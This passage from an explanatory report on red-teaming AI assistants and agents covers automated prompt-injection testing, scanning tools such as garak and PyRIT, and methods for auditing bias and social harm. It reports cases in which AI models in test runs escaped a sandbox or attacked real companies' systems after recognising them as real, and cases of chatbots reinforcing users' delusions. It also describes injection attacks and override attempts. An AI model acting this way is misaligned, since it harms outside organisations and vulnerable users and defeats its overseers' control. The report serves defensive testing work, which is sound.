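5. It inserts the most promising wording and runs the whole task. If the attack fails, the system finds out why. If the text never reached the model, it tries another position, and if the model received the text and ignored it, it tries another wording.

The diagnosis in the fifth step would be useful in any test. Suppose the shop's software passes only the first 500 words of each email to the model. An injection at the end of a long email would always fail, and the red team might conclude that the model was robust.

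Syros and colleagues tested eleven combinations of task and goal on an agent running GPT-4o, five times each. The agent began to pursue the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs but achieved it in only 18. For example, it never managed to add a webhook that would leak data from a software project, which required filling in a long form. The model also tended to abandon the attack when the instructions contained words like "delete". Including tests on other models and another agent design, Syros and colleagues found 44 attacks that worked from start to finish, and a person confirmed each one.

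The gap between 43 and 18 isn't very reassuring, because part of it comes from the agent's trouble with forms, which newer models handle better. A company that counted only completed attacks could find its agent becoming less secure as it became more capable, even if the model was no easier to fool than before.

Three of the 44 attacks crossed from one application to another. In one, text on a classified advertising site led the agent to delete a table from a separate database. Neither testing each application separately nor listing its permissions would have revealed this. The shop's tests should therefore include every account that its assistant can reach, even those unrelated to refunds.

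Newer systems try to get more information from each run. According to *ASPIRE* (2026), VeriGrey changes the injection based on which tools the agent called and in what order, and PI-Hunter traces each run to find where the injected text entered. The shop's own red team can do both because it can read the logs.

### What the testing tools contain

A small company doesn't have to build any of this from nothing. garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, and PyRIT, from Microsoft, are free tools that divide the work in similar ways but use different names:

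| Job | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the application | Generator | Prompt target |
| Supply the attacks | Probe | Prompt dataset or attack strategy |
| Change a prompt before sending it | Buff | Converter |
| Judge the reply | Detector | Scorer |
| Run everything in order | Harness | Executor |

garak is a scanner. Its user names a model on the command line, and garak chooses the probes, sends their prompts and runs the matching detectors on the replies. One probe might send requests in an unusual encoding, for example, and its detector would then look for signs that the model had decoded and followed them. A buff can paraphrase or translate the prompts first. *garak* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, explains that it is meant for security staff who don't know much about machine learning.

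PyRIT leaves more of the assembly to the tester, who combines a goal, a converter, an attack strategy and a scorer that judges the results. The strategy can be a whole search method such as PAIR or TAP. Testers can also write their own components. The shop could write a target that puts each prompt in an email in the test inbox and then asks for a summary, and a scorer that reads the payment log. TAP, a jailbreak method, could then be used to search for prompts that trigger undeserved refunds.

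Promptfoo works from a configuration file that lists the tests and the application to run them on, as *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes. This makes it easy to keep the tests with the application's code and run them automatically before each release. If last month's injection works again after a change to the system prompt, the shop finds out before the new version is released. The shop should also run the tests on a schedule, because the developer of the rented model may update it between the shop's releases.

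### What scanners miss

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compared garak, PyRIT and two other tools. It rated garak highly for its range of more than 20 pairs of attacks and detectors. But garak judged replies mainly by searching for particular strings, whereas PyRIT used a language model. Both methods make mistakes (see "Judging attacks and measuring success rates"), so two scanners can disagree about the same reply.

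*GreyZone* (2026), a more recent comparison, ran four tools on agents in 46 scenarios, three times each, and checked whether the agent had actually violated a policy.

| Tool | Runs with a verified violation, out of 138 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 | 25% |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 25% |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 25% |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 21% |

The ranking of the tools is weak evidence of which is better. Under a finer scoring system that gave part marks for partial leaks, PyRIT beat Dreadnode in two of the three repetitions and lost in the third. Dreadnode's total ranged from 8.5 to 12.5 points out of 46 on the same scenarios. A scan that finds nothing might therefore find something when repeated. The tools could also send only a limited number of messages, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more.

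The bigger gap is that a scanner, in its simplest setup, only sends prompts to a model and reads the replies. It doesn't put anything in the inbox or the delivery notes, and it can't detect whether a refund went out. It wouldn't have found Microsoft's outdated video software, though a conventional security scan might well have. It would also have missed EchoLeak unless somebody had monitored what the browser loaded. Although a clean report is good evidence about the prompts the scanner sent, it is weak evidence about the application as a whole.

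### Keeping the test contained

An automated attacker can itself cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems.

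All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. A partner company, Irregular, provided the test environment. The prompt told the model that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional one, attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In its written reasoning, it eventually identified the system as real, but it continued the attack.

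In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the credentials it collected there to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

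By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, although it says that Mythos 5 went too far whatever it believed about its surroundings. That is the company's judgement of its own mistake, and it has since signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an outside investigation. Only the newest of the three models stopped, but six runs in three different scenarios can't show that newer models are safer.

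The prompt's statement about internet access did more harm than good because it told the model that nothing it could reach was real, so the model treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks the model would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. A clear instruction wouldn't have been enough in OpenAI's case, where the models found a way through the isolation, so someone who can stop the test also needs to watch the logs.

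The shop's tests are much less dangerous, but a program that writes its own attacks and can use email or a browser needs the same precautions on a smaller scale. The test copy should contain only invented customers and no working passwords for the real systems. A dummy mail server should collect every outgoing message, because a successful attack might otherwise email a real person. The network should block everything except a short list of test machines, and the attacking program's instructions should include the same list. Before the exercise begins, somebody should try to open an ordinary website from the attacking program's machine and call off the test if the page loads.

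## How the method changes when the concern is social harm

The refund tests in the last section all began with somebody trying to cheat. Suppose instead that every customer is honest, but the assistant refuses refunds more often to people with certain kinds of names. The check in the payment software wouldn't catch this, because it only checks refunds that the assistant proposes. An attacker model wouldn't catch it either, because it would be looking for refunds that the assistant shouldn't have paid.

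### Six differences in design

| | Security vulnerability | Social harm |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an adversary? | Yes, and the threat model describes them | Often not. The customer may be asking an ordinary question |
| Who is harmed? | Usually the shop, or customers whose data leaks | The customer in the conversation, or a whole group |
| What counts as failure? | The assistant breaks a stated rule | The assistant treats people unfairly, demeans them or makes their situation worse |
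| Is one case enough? | Yes. One fraudulent refund proves the flaw | For a slur, yes. For unequal treatment, no |
| Who is qualified to judge? | Security staff, or a program that reads the payment log | It depends on the harm: clinicians, members of the group, or someone who can do the statistics |
| What does a repair look like? | A withdrawn permission or a new check | A change across many replies that doesn't make the service worse for everyone |

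Sinha and colleagues point out that conventional security teams mostly worry about damage to an organisation, such as lost money or reputation. The victim of a social harm may instead be a customer who doesn't know that anything went wrong. For example, someone who receives a polite refusal can't tell that the assistant granted the same request to somebody else.

The shop has a returns policy that defines an undeserved refund but no document that defines condescension. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a benchmark can measure only harms that people already recognise, so part of a red team's job is to define new ones. Some definitions can be concrete. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that an AI therapist should do when a patient is in immediate danger, each of which a tester can check for in a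 transcript: assess the danger, de-escalate, recommend emergency services and request a human consultation.

Applying a definition may take expertise that a security team lacks. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. For stereotypes, the experts may be the people stereotyped. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports that they rate the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders do (see "What social-harm red-teaming exercises have found").

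It is also harder to tell whether a repair has worked. The shop could close a gap between two groups by refusing more refunds to both, but that would not be an improvement. It could hide customers' names from the model, but the model could still infer a customer's group from spelling and grammar. Waiting for a more helpful model may not work either. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that further training for helpfulness alone increased a model's bias.

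The two goals overlap when somebody tries to extract harmful content. A troll who coaxes the assistant into a racist joke and posts a screenshot is an adversary, and a search method such as TAP is a good way to find out whether the trick would work. One reply is enough to prove the failure. But the joke harms the group it is about, and borderline jokes need a judge who understands the insult. *SocialHarmBench* tests this kind of misuse with 585 prompts on subjects such as propaganda and surveillance, covering 34 countries.

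### Changing one thing and comparing the replies

When there is no attacker, the basic tool is matched-prompt testing. The tester sends two requests that differ in only one respect, such as the customer's name, and compares the replies. Economists tested employers this way long before anyone applied the method to language models. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with equivalent qualifications and racially suggestive names. The names substantially affected how many applicants were called back, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes.

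The shop could run a version of this in five steps:

1. Collect a varied set of refund requests, including some that call for judgement, such as goods that arrived damaged.
2. Make two copies of each request, with a name typical of one group on the first and of another group on the second.
3. Send every copy to the assistant in a new conversation, with the same order data.
4. Record whether the assistant proposes a refund, refuses, or does something else, such as asking for a photograph.
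5. Compare the rates for the two groups.

The tester also has to decide beforehand which differences would be wrong. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* sorts pairs into those that should get the same response, those where the response should depend on the group, and those where either is acceptable. A refund decision belongs in the first category. The answer to a question about which plug fits a customer's sockets should depend on the country. For greetings, it might be acceptable either to use the customer's own language or to greet everyone the same way.

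Suppose the shop collects 1,000 independent replies for each group, and the assistant refuses 12% of group A's requests and 9% of group B's. The gap is 3 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if the shop repeated the test, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{1000}+\frac{0.09\times0.91}{1000}}\approx0.0137$$

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.3 to 5.7 points. The assistant probably treats the groups differently, but the difference could be trivial or nearly twice the measured gap. With only 100 replies per group, the interval would run from −5.5 to 11.5 points and the shop would learn almost nothing. To measure the gap to within one point, the shop would need about 7,200 replies per group.

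A reviewer could not find the problem by reading any single transcript, because all 120 refusals in group A and all 90 in group B could be courteous and give a plausible reason.

The calculation assumes independent replies, so the shop should send many different requests instead of repeating a few. Using one name per group causes a similar problem, because the model may associate that name with a celebrity, an age or a social class. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) therefore recommends using several names for each group.

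They also recommend measuring how often a model changes its answer to an identical request. In the shop example, suppose every request from a given group has the same chance of refusal. The two members of a matched pair would then receive different decisions 18.84% of the time. Two requests with the same name would receive different decisions almost as often, 18.75% of the time on average across the groups, so the 18.84% figure alone is little evidence of bias. The bias appears in the direction of the differences, since the assistant would refuse only the customer from group A in 10.9% of pairs and only the customer from group B in 7.9%.

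### Names, dialects and stated identities

The way a tester signals a demographic group can change the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared four ways of signalling race and found that they were not interchangeable. A company that tests only one of them could reach a different conclusion from a company that tests another.

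In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared users who state their identity with users who only write in a dialect. They asked models to complete about 2,200 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, the instruction was in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singaporean English or standard English, with no stated identity.

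With Google's Gemma 3 12B, stating "Black" instead of "White" raised the refusal rate by an estimated 7.5 percentage points. Of 1,743 failures to complete the sentence, only 38 were outright refusals on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking users for the full prompt when they had already given it.

Haq and Saldías also argue that dialect gets past the model's safety training, but their counts don't support this well for AAVE. The AAVE instruction drew 116 evasions and the standard English one drew 95, while the version with a stated Black identity drew 630. The other two stated identities drew 848 combined. The main difference seems to be whether the user stated an identity. The versions with a stated identity also mentioned the user's job and asked for help, which may have contributed.

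Customers rarely state their race in a refund request, so the shop should concentrate on the names and writing that its assistant receives. Software can rewrite a standard English email in a dialect, but *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) cautions that such a test provides evidence only of bias against that kind of text. The shop would need prompts that people wrote to find evidence of bias against speakers of the dialect. It already has real emails in imperfect English and could pair each one with a corrected copy that makes the same request.

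### What recent audits found

The largest recent tests found that models' short, structured decisions varied little with the name on the application. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 applications in each field, each under 40 names. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates.

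None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, about two of the 36 would be expected to appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if the models treated everyone identically. To check that their analysis could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero, so the analysis could have missed small biases.

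The design of the test affected the rankings at least as much as the names did. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, roughly twice the largest effect of any demographic group, although the data can't establish that the position effect is larger. The models always ranked the candidates as tied when all four applications were identical except for the names, or when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the models were asked afterwards what such a request was for, their answers usually described a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran had to disguise the comparison by giving the candidates applications of different quality and balancing the names across many rankings. The shop can avoid this problem by sending matched emails in separate conversations.

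Young and Matthews found a similar result in medicine. They presented 24 configurations of 17 models with patients in pain, varying only race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though about 69 would be expected to look significant by chance without it. Responses varied far more between models than between patients. For the same White male reference patient, the models chose the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of replies, depending on the model. But one of the two experiments couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so it was too imprecise to detect a gap as small as the shop's 3 points.

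These results are encouraging about current models' decisions, especially since earlier audits often found bias, but they provide less evidence about refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models about people with mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or working together. Some prompts described an American and others a North Korean. When asked how it would feel about the situation, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts describing a North Korean and 20 of 60 describing an American. When asked what to do, it refused 58 and 33, respectively. The other two models never refused.

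Bias tests often discard refusals before scoring, so they would miss a gap in how often different groups receive refusals. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and tried seven automated methods of scoring bias, including four model judges, but none identified the gap. Several scored a polite refusal as unbiased, so the group that received more refusals appeared to be treated better. Scoring with one word list did show a larger gap, but only because the list contained the word "can", which the software had extracted from "can't".

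A better judge of individual replies wouldn't solve this, because the unfairness shows only when groups are compared. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the content of the answers. Even this simple count can be wrong. Their original filter missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe, so Llama appeared to refuse North Korean prompts only 1.15 times as often in the second test, instead of 1.76. The shop could safely count a refusal as a success in a security test, but refusing an honest customer may be the very harm being assessed.

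### Generating the tests

The simplest alternative to writing thousands of matched emails by hand is a template with a blank for the name or group. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) traces this approach to software testing through CheckList, a method that swaps names and places in fixed sentences. A later collection, HolisticBias, supplies hundreds of descriptions of people to put in the blank.

Templates produce repetitive sentences, so newer systems have a language model write the pairs. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from 1,508 combinations of a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group. The tester also chooses an intent, such as asking a question or giving an instruction, and the model writes matched prompts that fit it. At first the prompts weren't properly matched, and the model needed numbered steps and an example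 to do better. The shop should also check a sample of its own pairs, because if two emails differ in tone as well as name, it can't tell which difference mattered.

Matched pairs can also test how a model treats different opinions. Anthropic tests its models for political bias by making requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, and has automated the test to cover thousands of prompts.

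Another approach starts from a taxonomy, a structured list of harms. The developers of the open model *Apertus* (2025) asked a language model for three situations in which a chatbot might cause each kind of harm, and then for three prompts per situation, or nine prompts per harm. In one situation, which is close to the shop's, a retail chatbot talks down to Ahmed, a customer who recently moved from Egypt, because of his accent or way of writing. Sending only Ahmed's message could reveal an openly insulting reply. To find out whether he gets slightly worse service, the shop would also have to send the same message from another customer and compare the replies.

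The taxonomy determines what the generated tests can find, so it matters who writes it. *Towards Automated Evaluation of Socio-Technical Harms in LLMs* built one with philosophers, legal scholars and social scientists, then surveyed 250 members of the public to calibrate it before generating conversations.

### Simulated users

Some harms take a whole conversation to develop, which makes matched prompts harder to use. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) points out that a tester can't replay an entire chat under a different name, because if the chatbot's first reply changes, the user's next message might change too. Testers can instead have a second language model play the user and respond to whatever the chatbot writes.

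*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) describes the most detailed recent example, SIM-VAIL, which tests how chatbots treat people with mental health problems. Three psychiatrists helped design its 30 simulated users, each of which combines one of five vulnerabilities with one of six things a person might want from the conversation. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment. For example, one user might be prone to mania and want approval for a risky decision, and another might be depressed and want to rely on the chatbot for company.

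Each simulated user talked to nine chatbots, three times each, which gives

$$5\times6\times9\times3=810$$

conversations of up to ten turns. The instructions prohibited the simulated users from asking directly for help with self-harm, violence or crime. A judge model then rated the chatbot's replies from 1, for no concern, to 10, for clearly harmful behaviour.

The chatbots' replies were rated more concerning as conversations went on, and the ratings rose fastest with simulated users prone to mania or psychosis. Those two groups also received the most concerning replies overall, while users with OCD received the least concerning. Among the chatbots, all from 2025 or earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average rating, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the worst. Healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things received significantly less concerning replies.

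Weilnhammer and colleagues think the danger often comes from behaviour that would help most people. Agreeing with users and taking their feelings seriously is usually kind, but it can strengthen a delusion. The shop's assistant could make a similar mistake if a customer wrote that they hadn't slept for three days, had ordered twelve guitars and had never felt better. A cheerful reply with a discount code would break no security rule and would be good service for almost anyone else.

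Weilnhammer and colleagues tested whether a single reply could change the course of a conversation. They replaced the first chatbot reply rated 7 or higher with a safer version and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were rated about 0.4 points lower than those in an unaltered copy of the conversation. The effect was small, but it showed no clear sign of fading.

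Steenstra and colleagues simulated 369 sessions of therapy for alcohol use disorder, using six AI agents and 15 simulated patients. Their software records each patient's supposed state of mind, such as hopelessness on a five-point scale, and updates it during the conversation. Some of the AI agents validated patients' delusions or failed to de-escalate a risk of suicide. Steenstra and colleagues argue that human role-players can't reveal slow psychological damage, because the therapy doesn't really affect them. This is true, but the therapy doesn't affect a language model either. The hopelessness score is the software's estimate of how a patient would react, and it needs checking against real patients.

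Other groups have found similar failures. In *Do No Harm*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with simulated counselling clients and found that the models reinforced delusions and gave medical advice they weren't authorised to give. *SimAI* (2026) ran long conversations with 42 simulated vulnerable users and reports the same patterns of failure that psychologists had found by playing such users themselves. This agreement is some evidence that the simulations are realistic, although neither the psychologists nor the models playing the users were actual patients.

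### What automation gains and loses

Scale is the strongest argument for automating these tests. Detecting a 3-point gap takes about a thousand replies per group, and no human team could write and read that many for every name, dialect and product. In SIM-VAIL, the judge model produced 82,277 ratings of individual replies, while the 27 clinicians who checked its ratings produced 488. Automation also lets the shop rerun the same simulated customers after every update, and it spares human testers from playing suicidal users all day.

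The drawbacks are most serious when models both play the user and judge the result, because they may share blind spots. SIM-VAIL used Claude models for both roles, and a Claude model got the best rating. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated that model's test with GPT-5 in both roles, its average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9 (lower is better). They note that this is still below GPT-5's own 3.02, but that score came from the original test, so the two are not strictly comparable. Two judge models from different companies agreed closely on whole conversations, with a correlation of 0.91, but they could be making the same mistakes ("Judging attacks and measuring success rates"). On individual replies, the correlation between the judge and clinicians was only 0.49, though the correlation between pairs of clinicians was even lower, at 0.41.

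Simulated people also tend to be stereotypes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' survey answers with those of real respondents. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that portrayals of marginalised groups were especially likely to be stereotypical. A test of how the shop treats immigrants could therefore measure how it treats a language model's stereotype of them.

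*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of the problem in retail. It compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who carried out customer service tasks with an AI agent. Changing the model that played the customer altered the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, three times the gap in the refund example. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of AAVE and Indian English, who are among the customers a fairness test most needs to represent.

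A third problem comes from searching for the worst possible reply. The first trained attackers, at DeepMind, had a reward that strongly favoured clearly offensive replies over doubtful ones. Training with that reward does little to make an attacker find slightly condescending replies, even if thousands of customers receive them. SIM-VAIL has a milder version of the same bias, because its simulated users were told to provoke failures and a conversation ended once one occurred. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor" because real patients are more varied than 30 profiles. That description makes sense for the range of possible failures, but failures could well be less frequent in ordinary conversations than in the simulated ones.

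Tests on deliberately difficult conversations can also give a misleading idea of progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that 18% of GPT-5.5's replies in simulated mental health conversations broke the company's policies, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a twentyfold improvement. When OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in real ChatGPT conversations, the estimated rate of mental health violations fell only from 0.03% to 0.02%. The difficult conversations were based on cases that earlier models had handled badly, which gave the newer model more room to improve. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations don't represent ordinary use, and it repeats the warning in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

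Replaying real conversations complements simulation, because the users are real and most of them aren't trying to provoke anything. But it tests only one reply at a time, so it can't show where the conversation would have gone next. The shop could replay last month's refund emails before each update, with its customers' permission, and compare refusal rates between groups. A gap wouldn't prove the assistant was unfair, since one group may have sent in more late returns. To check, the shop could change only the names in the refused emails and in a matching sample of accepted ones, then send them all again.

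## What social-harm red-teaming exercises have found

A program can count how often the shop's assistant refuses each group of customers, but recognising an insult or a stereotype usually requires people. Their findings depend on who they are and what the organisers asked them to look for. In January 2024, Google DeepMind ran an exercise called STAR that tried to control both.

### Instructions with blanks to fill in

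Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, wanted to stop testers from crowding around a few familiar attacks. For each conversation, software filled in a template with a random combination of instructions:

- a rule from the developer's safety policy that the model should break, such as the one against hate speech;
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high);
- a use to imitate, such as searching for information;
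- a topic, which the tester chose before starting;
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

A tester at the shop might have to get the AI assistant to be condescending, but not openly hostile, to an older woman complaining about a kettle.

In STAR, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model, averaging 16 turns each. They were paid for their time rather than for each success, so they had no reason to rush.

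With random combinations, the shop can use the same conversations to answer several questions. If it used four kinds of complaint, three levels of hostility and ten groups of customers, 1,200 conversations would give it about 120 per group and 400 per level. But it would have only about ten for each of the 120 full combinations, too few to say much about any of them. Weidinger and colleagues limited their groups to certain pairs of race and gender for this reason.

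The combination of race and gender made a significant difference to how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes, but neither did on its own, so testing them separately would have missed the effect. In exploratory tests, the model was more likely to produce such content about some groups of non-white women.

Weidinger and colleagues checked whether the instructions had steered STAR's testers by comparing a sample of their conversations with samples from two less structured exercises: Anthropic's from 2022, in which crowdworkers chose their own topics, and a public contest at DEF CON in 2023. Software sorted the sampled conversations by meaning into 20 clusters. The three clusters about gender bias, racism and hatred of particular groups contained 51% of STAR's conversations, 15% of Anthropic's and 7% of DEF CON's. Anthropic's crowdworkers had favoured crime and explicit stories,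 while many DEF CON contestants had tried to obtain passwords and personal data.

The comparison is good evidence that testers follow instructions, and it undermines the idea that leaving them free to choose gives broader coverage. It does not show that structured instructions find more failures, because the three exercises attacked different models and STAR had asked for exactly these subjects. None of the three closely resembled a fourth sample of real conversations that users had flagged as bad, which were more often about advice, software or refusals.

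### Raters from the group under attack

Two people rated each STAR conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and explained their ratings in writing. When the tester had targeted a group, the raters normally belonged to that group. Medical professionals rated the conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs.

If the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person with the same kind of background arbitrated. The arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then added a rating and an explanation. Arbitrators usually weighed the two arguments instead of simply siding with one rater. The researchers kept all three ratings.

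To test whether matching made a difference, Weidinger and colleagues also gave some conversations to raters from outside the targeted group. For hate speech, group members judged that the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be chance. The paper also gives a combined figure for outsiders, 30% in the text and 39% in a table, but neither can be right if outsiders flagged 41% of each kind.

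Both kinds of rater judged only 17% of these conversations, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations. However, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* found a difference in the same direction when both kinds of rater judged the same conversations.

The written explanations suggest why the ratings differed. Members of the group objected more often than outsiders to indirect allusions and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders objected more often when the model failed to challenge something offensive a user had said, and they were also more likely to cite a refusal or disclaimer as a reason to pass a reply.

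Half of the attacks on each group came from its own members, and these succeeded about as often as the others, with no detectable difference. A company that can afford only a few people from a particular group should probably ask them to rate the replies rather than write attacks.

### The contest at DEF CON

The DEF CON contest was the first large public exercise of its kind, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It ran for two and a half days in August 2023, and 2,244 people attacked eight models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They could choose among 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting a model to assert that one group of people is less valuable than another. When contestants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading.

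According to the organisers' summary, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the contestants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384, of which the graders accepted 2,702. That is 42%, although the summary gives 45.39%. The acceptance rates for individual challenges, which ITPro Today reported, varied widely:

| Challenge | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 76% |
| Invent a place | 61% |
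| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 40% |
| Call one group less valuable than another | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

These figures measure how often a grader agreed with a contestant who already believed the attack had worked. They leave out every conversation that the contestant gave up on, so they are not success rates in the sense used earlier in this report. The high figure for arithmetic partly reflects how easy it is to recognise a wrong sum.

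The most useful finding was that ordinary use can mislead a model. Asking a question with a false assumption in it often worked, whereas telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, and the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. The organisers' report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), points out that users do the same thing by accident when they tell a chatbot what they believe and then ask about it.

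The three challenges about demographic bias and inconsistent treatment account for fewer than 10% of the contestants' conversations, while the credit card challenge alone accounts for 13%. The contest therefore provides more evidence about whether models reveal secret information than about whether they treat people unequally.

A follow-up at DEF CON in 2024 defined failure differently. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model, against its documentation. A flaw was any unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The participants wrote 200 reports and earned $7,400 in bounties. Using the documentation as the standard settles many arguments about what counts as a failure, but only for harms that the documentation mentions.

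### Cultural bias in Asia

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit that had helped organise the first DEF CON contest, looked for stereotypes that testers in Europe or America would be unlikely to think of. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers a half-day contest in Singapore for 54 experts on language, society and culture from nine Asian countries, and an online contest for 308 people from seven.

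The organisers began by asking the experts which biases mattered in their countries. They started with the categories of an American benchmark, and the experts added to them. The Indian team put caste first, and the South Korean team added physical appearance. The Vietnamese team was concerned about bias against the young, because people in Vietnam generally associate age with wisdom.

The testers then had to behave like ordinary users. They could not ask for an offensive story, but they could, for example, ask for advice about a new colleague who might soon become pregnant. They earned three points if they succeeded with one message, two if they needed two messages and one if they needed three. Each team tested three of four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya and SEA-LION, which specialises in Southeast Asian languages.

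In the Singapore contest, testers flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In 86% of the accepted cases, the tester needed only one message to get the biased reply. The table shows the share of flagged replies that the annotators accepted.

| Kind of bias | In English | In regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% | 64.8% |
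| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Social class or wealth | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Specific to one country | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| All | 49.2% | 67.2% |

IMDA takes the gap between the columns as a sign that models' safeguards may be weaker outside English, except in Mandarin and Hindi. That is plausible, but the gap could have other causes. IMDA's associates graded the English replies, while an annotator from each country graded the replies in that country's language. If people who know a culture notice more of its insults, as STAR's hate speech results suggest, some of the gap comes from differences between the graders. Testers may also have written better prompts in their own languages.

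Some individual cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. One tester asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matched local stereotypes. But a model that assigned those three names to the three crimes at random would produce this result one time in six.

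Other testers forced the models to choose, for example by asking which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA suspects that the models sometimes just picked the first group mentioned, and recommends reversing the order to check. Still, many of the examples are convincing. When a tester asked in Hindi which part of India a neighbour who cooked smelly food came from, a model answered "Uttar Pradesh".

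IMDA held another challenge in 2026, with over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), the challenge tested whether applications leak data. Its results therefore can't show whether cultural bias has decreased in newer models.

Humane Intelligence has also taken the method to smaller groups. With UNESCO, it produced a playbook that presents red teaming as a tool for people outside the industry and includes example tests for stereotypes and for ways generative AI could enable violence against women online (UNESCO, 2025). The nonprofit also ran a workshop with Columbia University on chatbots for schools, and the organisers found the results "sobering" (Tech Policy Press, *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond*, 2025).

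### Fixed questions, attackers and ordinary users

All of these exercises asked people to look for failures, so they can't show how often ordinary users run into them. The US standards agency NIST addressed this in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tests each application in three ways:

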